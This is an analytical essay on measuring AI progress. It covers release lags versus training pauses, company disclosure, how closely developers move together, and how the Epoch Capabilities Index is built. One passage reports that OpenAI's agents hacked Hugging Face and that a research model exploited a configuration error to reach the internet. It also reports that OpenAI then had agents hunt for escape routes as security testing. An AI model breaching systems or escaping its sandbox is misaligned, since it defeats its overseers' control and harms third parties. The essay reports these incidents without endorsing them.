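When a company shelves a finished model, its researchers can still study it, use it and build on it, so internal capability doesn't fall. A company that stops training may delay its next models. In the formula, a delayed release raises *L* and a training pause lowers *g*.

Withholding models and pausing research both produce a flat stretch in the release history. An outsider can't easily tell them apart while it lasts, but they have different effects afterwards. Suppose Birch, which gains one point a month, withholds its models for three months but continues its research. When it releases its latest model, its public score returns to the old trend line. If Birch instead stops all research for three months, it can resume at the old rate, but its score will stay three points below the old trend unless it later progresses faster than before.

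OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the second half of 2026. The first time was in July, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research continued, including runs on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, though OpenAI says that most of the computing power for those runs went to testing safety and security improvements.

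On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in the company's safety rules. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

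These three percentages also imply the size of Astra's share. For a 17.2 percent rise in other work to offset 85 percent of the fall in Astra work, the other work must have started about three times as large. Astra therefore had roughly a quarter of the chips, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that computing power moves to other uses when a company restricts one model.

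So August was a much bigger slowdown for OpenAI's most capable model than for the company as a whole. Work on the redirected chips may have led to ideas or smaller models that later helped Astra, or it may have been of little value to Astra. The total doesn't show which, because it measures how much the chips were used, not how much the models improved.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this 22 days later, on 23 October, according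 to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Even if all progress had stopped during both pauses, the loss at 15 points a year would have been about 0.6 points over the two weeks and 0.5 over the eleven days. The total of about one point is well inside the uncertainty range of most individual ECI scores, so it would be too small to detect with the index. Withholding a new model for 50 days hides about two points of progress from the public, but the developer still has that progress. The controls that OpenAI kept after the pauses may slow progress more than the pauses themselves did. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, which could slow some kinds of work for as long as the restriction lasts.

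*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If companies agreed only to delay releases, outsiders would see progress slow while internal capability kept rising. If they agreed to train more slowly, the best public models could still improve for a while as companies released what they had already built.

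### Commercial reasons

Companies may also hold models back because they are expensive to run, because a cheaper model sells better, or because no competitor has pressured them to release. These motives are plausible, but there is less direct evidence for them than for safety. OpenAI attributed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to the model's behaviour, and Zuckerberg attributed Muse's delay to safety and security. Neither cited cost or competition. Companies may prefer to give reasons that reflect well on them, but that possibility isn't evidence of a commercial motive in a particular case.

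OpenAI's prices show why it might not need to sell its largest model to everyone. By its own figures, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost per task. On a test of everyday tasks, Sol beat the older GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Many customers would choose Sol, and a company with limited chips might want them to. But OpenAI released both GPT-6.2 models on the same day, so this is evidence of how it divides its products, not that it chose to withhold one.

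Competition could lengthen or shorten the lag between building a model and releasing it. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, and advertised a win over Anthropic's Fable on a benchmark of professional work. If OpenAI wanted attention before the listing, it had a reason to hurry. But it had also cancelled its previous flagship, which was another reason to release a new one quickly, so we can't infer the motive from the date alone.

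Product tiers can delay some customers' access to a model after the company has finished it. If a developer first offers a new model on an expensive plan and later includes it in a cheap one, customers on the cheap plan see progress later than those on the expensive plan. A forecaster should decide whose access counts before comparing dates, and then keep to that choice.

### Use before release

A model can affect the pace of research before the public has heard of it. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop with participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the workshop's finding that companies already use their best models to help build better ones, and that researchers often start using new models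 before their release.

Some of the evidence comes from anecdotes by unnamed participants. A machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. These accounts are good evidence that the practice exists, since both people were in a position to know, but weak evidence of how much it speeds up research as a whole. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

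OpenAI has since published more systematic figures. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' working time. These figures don't separate released models from unreleased ones, and an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's. However, the GPT-6.2 system card provides direct evidence for two named models, stating that OpenAI had been using them internally.

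Internal use complicates the formula because *C* and *L* can then affect each other. If a company holds a model back for six months while its researchers use it, they may develop the next model faster, even though the release history shows no progress. The company's rivals can't use the model during those months. A longer lag could therefore make a developer appear slower while it is gaining on its rivals.

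Toner and colleagues warn that faster research could widen the gap between the best public systems and the best ones inside companies. This can happen even if companies wait just as long before releasing a system, because the gap in points is the developer's yearly gain, *g*, times the lag in years. With a four-month lag, the gap is five points when the developer gains 15 points a year and ten points when it gains 30.

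### What developers could disclose

For a released model, an outsider could calculate the lag from its score, its release date and the date when it first reached roughly that score. Developers already publish the score and the release date. Publishing the other date at launch would do them little competitive harm, since rivals could by then test the model themselves. These disclosures wouldn't cover models like GPT-6.1 Astra, which have no release date, so an average based only on released models would understate the lag.

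Others have already proposed collecting more than dates, though mostly for other purposes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), mainly at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from that. The metrics include models' scores on research tasks, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and how a company divides its computing power.

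Scores on research tasks would help reveal the lag if a company dated them and included its unreleased models. How the company divides its computing power would help distinguish a delay from a pause, since a company that is only withholding a finished model has no need to cut its training. In OpenAI's August figures, the total barely moved while work on its best model fell by more than half, so a useful report would have to break the figures down by class of model.

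METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish evidence about what happens inside them. Its guidance includes how to analyse whether AI is speeding up the growth of a developer's internal capabilities. In an earlier comment on American AI policy, METR also suggested that the government prepare to require reports of training runs above a certain size and measure how much the leading companies rely on AI for research. From reports of large training runs, officials would learn of a possible new model months before its release, but not how good it was.

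OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Its September post is an example of the tracking it has in mind. The post contains a lot about how researchers use agents and how the company allocates its chips, but it doesn't give a dated series of capability scores for unreleased models. A requirement modeled on the post would help outsiders understand OpenAI's research, but they would still have to guess how far its releases lag behind what it has built. Toner and colleagues complain more broadly that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and that the transparency laws passed so far don't focus on it.

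The main objection to disclosure is that it could help rivals. A company that learns a competitor has a much better model in reserve may spend more, cut its own testing short, or copy whatever it can infer about the method. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a METR post that argues for openness about unreleased models, concedes that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It calls on companies to publish their policies and report any dangerous capabilities they find, but not to disclose everything about their models. OpenAI also says it must protect proprietary information.

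Chan and colleagues suggest reporting sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments, which could then publish totals for the whole industry. A forecaster could correct a field-wide trend using the average lag across the leading developers, without any company having to reveal its own. Such an average would be much less useful to someone judging the field from OpenAI alone, who needs OpenAI's own lag.

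In a joint exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve which non-public evidence it published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies are more likely to take part on those terms, but they can also withhold the figures that would reveal how far their releases lag behind what they have built. Anthropic likewise kept much of METR's later evidence private. Dates and overall scores are less useful to a competitor than training methods, so a company could release the dates and scores but keep the rest private.

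## How closely do AI developers move together?

Even if OpenAI published the scores of all its unreleased models, forecasters would still need a reason to think that Google or Anthropic was improving at the same pace. It helps to split a developer's progress over any period into two parts:

*developer's gain = common component + developer-specific component*

The *common component* of a company's gain is the part it shares with the rest of the field, for instance because everyone can buy better chips. The *developer-specific component* comes from the company's own timing, computing power, choices and luck. One company's gain is a good guide to the field's gain when the common component makes up most of it.

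Correlating two developers' scores doesn't show how large the common component is. Nearly every developer's best score has risen since 2023, so any two will correlate strongly, as the heights of two unrelated children would. Comparing gains over the same period is more informative. Epoch AI's September table of ECI scores gives these gains in each developer's best score:

| Developer | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Total |
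|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12.4 | 6.6 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 15.7 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| Google | 17.9 | 4.1 | 22.0 |
| xAI | 16.2 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| Meta | 4.1 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 13.4 | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Alibaba (China) | 15.7 | 11.7 | 27.4 |
| Mistral (France) | 6.6 | 7.2 | 13.7 |

Over the twenty months, seven of the eight developers improved by between 11 and 17 points a year. In 2026 alone, annual rates ranged from 6 points for Google to 33 for Meta. Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral improved faster in 2026 than in 2025, while OpenAI, Google, xAI and, by a small margin, DeepSeek improved more slowly. Release timing accounts for some of these differences, since the data end two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

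The table also overstates how closely developers move together, because it includes only those with recent scores. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese start-up 01.AI have ECI scores for models from 2023 and the first half of 2024, but none for later models.

### What developers share

Developers share suppliers. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, fitted growth curves to Epoch AI's data and found that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 to 2024. Growth like that helps every company that buys from Nvidia, but it doesn't determine who gets the chips or how many of its chips a company uses for a single model.

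Methods spread too. To measure how much, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. They fitted this equation:

*log-odds of a correct answer = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder*

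A model that scores *y* has log-odds of ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)). The estimate of *b* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The period effect captures progress that all developers made from one period to the next with compute held fixed, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage over small developers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

An effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/*b*). The period effect for late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.69, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

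That factor combines published papers, imitation, hiring and every other way know-how passes between companies. Some of these channels can be observed separately. For example, many developers build directly on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) others have published. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on one public leaderboard to just 211 base models.

Training a model on another model's answers also works. DeepSeek retrained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI scored the original Llama at 47 percent, the retrained version at 56 percent and R1 at 72 percent. This is evidence that the technique is effective, but because DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, it isn't evidence that companies secretly train on their rivals' outputs.

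### What stays inside a company

Some companies also consistently get more out of their compute than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft 60 times as much. Better data, undisclosed methods and good engineering could all contribute, and the equation can't separate them. A company that trained its models with exam questions in mind would also look efficient.

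The differences among the companies competing for the lead are much less clear. The published coefficients imply efficiency factors of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the coefficients. The data don't establish that any of the three is more efficient than the others, or even than a small developer. For large proprietary models, the researchers had to rely on outside guesses about training compute.

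Training compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, developer effects about 14 percent, and shared progress about 7 percent. Almost half comes from differences between models that the equation doesn't capture. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and date. A single release is therefore a noisy measure even of its own developer, let alone the field.

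The 7 percent for shared progress doesn't settle the matter in favour of developer-specific causes, because it measures differences among models that vary enormously in size, most of which were never near the frontier. To measure progress at the top, Mertens and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Compute is a separate term in the equation, neither common nor developer-specific, but if the leading developers all scale up at about the same time, most of that 2.9 is common.

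The exact split depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. They put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch's figure and the same coefficients, compute contributes about 2.1 and GPT-4.5 looks much less wasteful. Compute is still the largest factor, as it was when they dropped all the models whose compute figures came from that source.

A more serious limitation for forecasters is that each developer effect is constant over the whole period, so if a company was getting better at using its compute, the improvement is counted in the remainder. The study can therefore detect a lasting advantage but not a growing one. Its main analysis also leaves out reasoning models. When the researchers added ten of them, including o1, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

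Compute budgets don't determine rankings either. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored about three points lower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 using about a seventh of GPT-5's compute, but it came out eight months after GPT-5.

### Months behind the trend

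A gap in points is easier to grasp as a length of time. If the frontier rises at a steady rate, the conversion is

*months behind = (trend score today − developer's best score) ÷ points per month*

A forum post in early 2026 compared each developer with a trend of 15 points a year, recording how close the developer had come to the trend line and how far behind it had fallen. The last column below repeats the comparison for 1 September 2026, using Epoch AI's September scores and its newer trend of 14 points a year.

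| Developer | Closest | Furthest behind | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sep 2024) | 3.0 |
| Google | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 6.8 |
| xAI | 1.0 behind (Jul 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) | 7.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 behind (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 behind (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) | 8.5 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 behind (Jul 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) | 7.4 |
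| Mistral | 4.6 behind (Jul 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) | 19.2 |
| Meta | 5.0 behind (Jul 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) | 8.5 |

Between releases, a developer's lag grows by one month every month. Anthropic's lag reached both its largest and smallest values in the same month, because the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it by about six months in a day. Most developers' largest lag therefore comes just before a release, and reflects the wait between releases as much as the quality of their research.

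The trend is also a fitted line, so every developer can be behind it at once. All eight were behind it on 1 September 2026, because the line had kept rising since June while no model had set a record. The gap between two developers does not depend on the line's position. Google was 3.8 months behind OpenAI that day.

A single lag hides differences in what each company is good at. The June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost three points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on the ECI, but METR measured its time horizon at 39 minutes, about half of Opus 4's 80 minutes.

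### Who has led

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. This makes the race between companies look closer than it was, because the count is of models and goes up whenever OpenAI beats its own record. The September edition of the index also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, though not exactly the same ones. Eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model, and the lead passed from one company to another nine times.

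Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead since GPT-4's release. OpenAI led for 668 of the 915 days (73 percent) from 29 February 2024 to 1 September 2026. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

Someone who followed only OpenAI would thus have had a fair idea of where the public frontier was for most of those two and a half years, but picking OpenAI as the developer to follow relies on hindsight. In July 2024, Anthropic led, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one point behind it and level with OpenAI's best model. Nobody could have told from the scores that summer which of the three would be the best to follow.

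### Open-weight and Chinese models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run or modify the models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch's October 2025 figure was three months.

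They also give the average gap as 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That sounds like a longer lag, since gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months at 14 points a year, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in months and the gap in points are separate measurements, and converting one into the other can be misleading.

The September scores allow a more recent check. On 15 July 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score almost eight months earlier. The next day another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro had been the first model to exceed that score, four months and eleven days earlier. The latest lag is therefore close to Edwards and Emberson's average, but it was nearly twice as long the day before.

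Kimi K3 also has the highest score of any Chinese model in the table. Epoch AI had earlier compared Chinese and US models and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14). Kimi K3's release brought the gap close to its historical minimum.

### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI's reasoning models are a good test of how quickly one developer's advance becomes common. It released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini's score 130 days later, and the next day Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came within half a point of it. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 142.7, and catching up with that took longer:

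| Developer | First model to reach o1's score | Date | Days after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 156 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 204 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 220 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 286 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 324 |
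| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 477 |

Mistral had still not quite reached o1's score by 1 September 2026, though its best model was only 0.2 points short.

The catch-up dates are less exact than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 69 days after o1, scored 0.9 points lower, well within the margin of error. On GPQA Diamond it beat o1, 80 percent to 77, in the best runs that Epoch AI lists. Grok 3 scored 76 percent on the same test in April 2025, so xAI could claim to have caught up three months before Grok 4. DeepSeek was the first rival to pass o1-mini, with an open-weight model, but it took longer than Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba to reach o1.

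Release dates can't show who copied whom. Google and Anthropic may have been working on similar methods before September 2024, and OpenAI's success may simply have persuaded them to devote more computing power to those methods. Either way, OpenAI's initial advantage became common among the leading American developers within about seven months and among three Chinese developers within eleven. A sudden jump by one developer may be weak evidence of what its rivals can do at the time, but a good sign of where they will be half a year later, provided they can work out how it was done.

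OpenAI had already demonstrated o3 when Google passed o1, and it released o3 sixteen days later. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting models behind the faster trend, so the trend is not independent evidence that the whole field sped up together.

### Meta and xAI

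Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score of 133.0 and did not release a higher-scoring model for 367 days. In that year, the public frontier rose by almost 14 points. By 7 April 2026, Meta was 25.5 points behind the leader and 22 months behind the trend. Muse Spark, released the next day, reduced those gaps to 6 points and 6 months.

Meta's gain over the preceding year was zero as of 7 April and almost 20 points as of 8 April. The first figure was far too low as a guide to the field's progress, and the second was too high.

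A general shortage of chips can't explain why Meta fell behind, since its rivals kept advancing. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifteenth of its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six weeks earlier. Given Meta's resources, the smaller training run looks more like a choice than a limit. Meta later set up a new AI laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and Muse Spark was its first model. The recovery fits the view that staff and management matter, but one case isn't enough to separate their effect from that of a bigger training budget.

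xAI's early record would have misled an observer in a different way. Between Grok-2 in December 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, its best score rose by 16 points in 209 days, or 28 points a year, twice as fast as the trend. This was *catch-up growth*, fast improvement by a developer closing a gap to a frontier that others have already reached. Grok-2 started far behind, and xAI could aim for results that others had already shown to be possible.

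Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the public frontier, but xAI's progress then slowed sharply. From Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, its models gained 9.2 points in 399 days, or 8.5 a year. The frontier rose by nearly 14 points a year over the same period. An estimate of the field's pace based on xAI's first seven months would have been twice the actual rate, and one based on the following year would have been more than a third too low.

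### A projection from models named GPT

O'Neill and colleagues use the shortcut in a published paper that is mainly about economics. To show where AI is heading, they project METR's time horizons to 2030, using the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success. Their chart shows all 32 models in METR's data, but the trend line is based on only the ten with "gpt" in their names, a detail given only in the supplement.

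The horizon on the trend line doubles about every 7 months. A separate fit to all 32 models gives 6.8 months, with a 95 percent range of 6.0 to 7.8. The difference between the two estimates hardly matters compared with the uncertainty in the 32-model fit. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling time of 7 months implies a horizon nearly 190 times as long by the start of 2030, and 6.8 months implies about 220 times, but the range on the 32-model fit runs from about 110 to 450 times.

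The similar slopes do not establish that GPT models are a reliable stand-in for the field. The ten GPT models are part of the 32, and both sets begin with GPT-2 in February 2019 and end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Lines fitted to nearly seven years of growth with the same endpoints are bound to have similar slopes. The 32 models also don't track only the frontier, since some set no record when they came out. A fit to record-setters alone could have a different slope.

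Selecting by name doesn't even capture OpenAI's own progress. It leaves out o1 and o3, which each led the ECI, because OpenAI named them differently. It includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released two days before GPT-5 that scored nine points lower. The series has no models between GPT-4o in May 2024 and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, almost fifteen months in which reasoning models arrived and spread.

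Using the line to forecast AI progress assumes that OpenAI stays near the frontier, that its GPT-named models keep representing its best work, and that the average pace since 2019 continues. The first two assumptions held well enough at the start and end of this series, when GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. The third is harder to check with these ten models, because none of them came out in the months when the frontier's pace seems to have changed.

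## How can models from different developers be put on one scale?

To say that Google was 3.8 months behind OpenAI, you need a score that means the same thing for both companies' models. Raw benchmark results don't provide one, because each developer chooses which results to publish at a launch, and two rival models may have few or no tests in common.

Models eventually score near the maximum on old tests, as they did on MMLU, and very hard tests can't separate weak models. GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Even within mathematics, scores depend heavily on the test. In a table from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scores 78 percent on a mock competition exam and 19 percent on FrontierMath.

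To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table.

### Fitting the scale

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped, or *logistic*, curve:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

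Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
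|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it stops being useful sooner as models improve.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted the values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They did not give the program release dates, training compute or the developer of each model, so any rise in the fitted capabilities over time comes from the scores.

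Many different sets of values would fit equally well. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves *C − D* unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes, as far as the predictions go. Ho and colleagues removed this ambiguity by choosing one benchmark, an old test of common sense called WinoGrande, and setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the results to fit its two anchor models:

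*ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)*

An ECI point is thus a twentieth of the gap between those two models. If new test results widened that gap by 5 percent, every other gap on the scale would shrink by nearly 5 percent, even between models that nobody had retested.

### Two models with no test in common

Suppose Alder's new model has a score only on an easy test, Birch's has a score only on a hard test, and Cedar's model has scores on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both tests have a known slope of 0.1 and that the easy test has a difficulty of 130.

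| Developer | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 88% | not taken | 150 |
| Birch | not taken | 62% | 155 |
| Cedar | 73% | 27% | 140 |

Turning the curve around gives capability as a function of the score:

*C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α*

Cedar's model scored 73 percent on the easy test, which puts it at 140, about 10 points above that test's difficulty of 130. The same model scored 27 percent on the hard test, which puts it about 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test must be at 150. Birch's model scored 62 percent on the hard test, about 5 points above its difficulty, which puts the model at 155. Alder's model scored 88 percent on the easy test, which puts it at 150. Birch's model is therefore five points ahead of Alder's, although its raw score is 26 percentage points lower.

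The comparison between Alder and Birch depends entirely on Cedar. If Cedar had trained its model on problems like those in the hard test, and the model had scored 38 percent instead of 27, the hard test would appear to have a difficulty of 145. Birch's model would then fall to 150, level with Alder's, even though neither model had changed.

Real data have many such links, so one odd result does less harm. The slopes, which this example treated as known, must also be estimated from the data. Requiring at least four results per model helps with both because it ensures more overlap between benchmarks.

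The fitted curves predicted actual scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, which benefits a developer that is especially good at mathematics.

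### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI kept the curve but changed how it is fitted. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty ranges and the ability to compare models directly.

The old method used the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the data. The Bayesian method generates thousands of such sets, in which values that fit the data well appear more often. A model's ECI is now its average capability across these sets, and its 90 percent range leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of values.

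Epoch AI can find the probability that one model is more capable than another by counting the sets in which it ranks higher. The old method gave only a range for each model, and overlapping ranges don't give that probability. GPT-6 Astra has a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. These probabilities don't account for doubt about whether the benchmarks measure general capability.

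The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and models the noise as smaller near 0 and 100 percent. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50 percent, the method has them vary by 6 points around 90 percent and by 2 points around 99. A small error near 100 percent therefore counts for more than it did under the earlier method.

No finite capability gives an expected score of 100 percent on a logistic curve, and the probability distribution that Epoch AI uses can't produce exactly 100 either. Epoch AI therefore *clips* perfect scores to 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They might, because near the top of the curve a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's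 slope, 99 percent corresponds to a capability 22 points above the difficulty, and 99.9 percent to one 33 points above. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise keep its ECI from moving that far, but the effect is greatest for the strongest models, which are the ones with perfect scores. Epoch AI limits the problem by scoring only models with at least four results between 10 and 90 percent.

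According to Epoch AI, the revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is too small to change the general picture, but comparisons between individual models still need scores from the same edition. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November, Epoch AI put Astra at 169 and the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Fable 5.2 therefore leads by five points, but using the older Astra score would make the lead eight. The extra three points equal about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of Astra's rise may come from new benchmark results as well as the change of method.

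### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic has included its own version of the index, called AECI, in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview. The company adapted Epoch AI's code and added benchmarks of its own. AECI covers about 300 models, most from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Anthropic can write harder private benchmarks when public ones saturate, and outsiders can't train on questions they have never seen. But few scores connect these internal tests to the public data, so Anthropic's models and its rivals' are in roughly the position of Alder and Birch, with only a few Cedars between them. AECI can be quite good at comparing one Claude model with the next and still be poor at comparing Claude with GPT.

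AECI scores also shouldn't be compared with public ECI scores. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Mythos Preview at 159.2 on AECI in April. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the public index, but the 2.5-point difference doesn't measure the gap between the models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses AECI values read off a plot because Anthropic published no table of them.

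The number of tests behind a new model's score has also changed. Anthropic used 25 at an earlier launch and 11 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the tests were equally informative and their errors independent, this drop would make the score's random error about 50 percent larger.

Changing the mix of tests could distort the score more, because it can push the score in one direction. Suppose a model performs at a level of 165 on coding tests and 155 on all others, and every test counts equally. Its score would be about 161 if 15 of 25 tests were coding tests, and about 163 if 9 of 11 were. An equally capable successor would therefore appear two points better because of the tests Anthropic dropped. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened with Opus 4.8, since the tests are mostly private. A faster rise in AECI should therefore be checked on a fixed set of tests before anyone attributes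 it to faster research.

### How measurement can favour one developer

Public scores can also be biased because developers choose which results to publish. Suppose Alder runs ten tests whose results scatter around its model's true level with a standard deviation of five ECI points. If it publishes only the best four, they will overstate the model's level by about 4.5 points on average, or nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select their results. It runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike, so the real bias should be smaller than in this example.

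Like a constant release lag, a constant bias distorts a developer's measured level but not its measured rate of progress. But if Alder used to publish all ten results and has just started choosing which ones to publish, its progress will appear to accelerate with its next model.

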